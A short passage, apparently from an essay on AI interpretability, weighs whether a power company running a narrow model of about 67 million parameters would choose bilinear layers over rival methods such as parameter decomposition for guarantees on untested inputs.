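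This argument avoids the problem of adoption, but the model still has to be interpreted. A narrow task probably involves fewer features than general text, which should help, as it did with handwritten digits. But narrow systems can also be small, and the rival methods are most practical on small models. Parameter decomposition already works, imperfectly, on an ordinary transformer with 67 million parameters. For a power company with a model of that size, the choice of bilinear layers would depend on whether it needs guarantees that hold for untested inputs.
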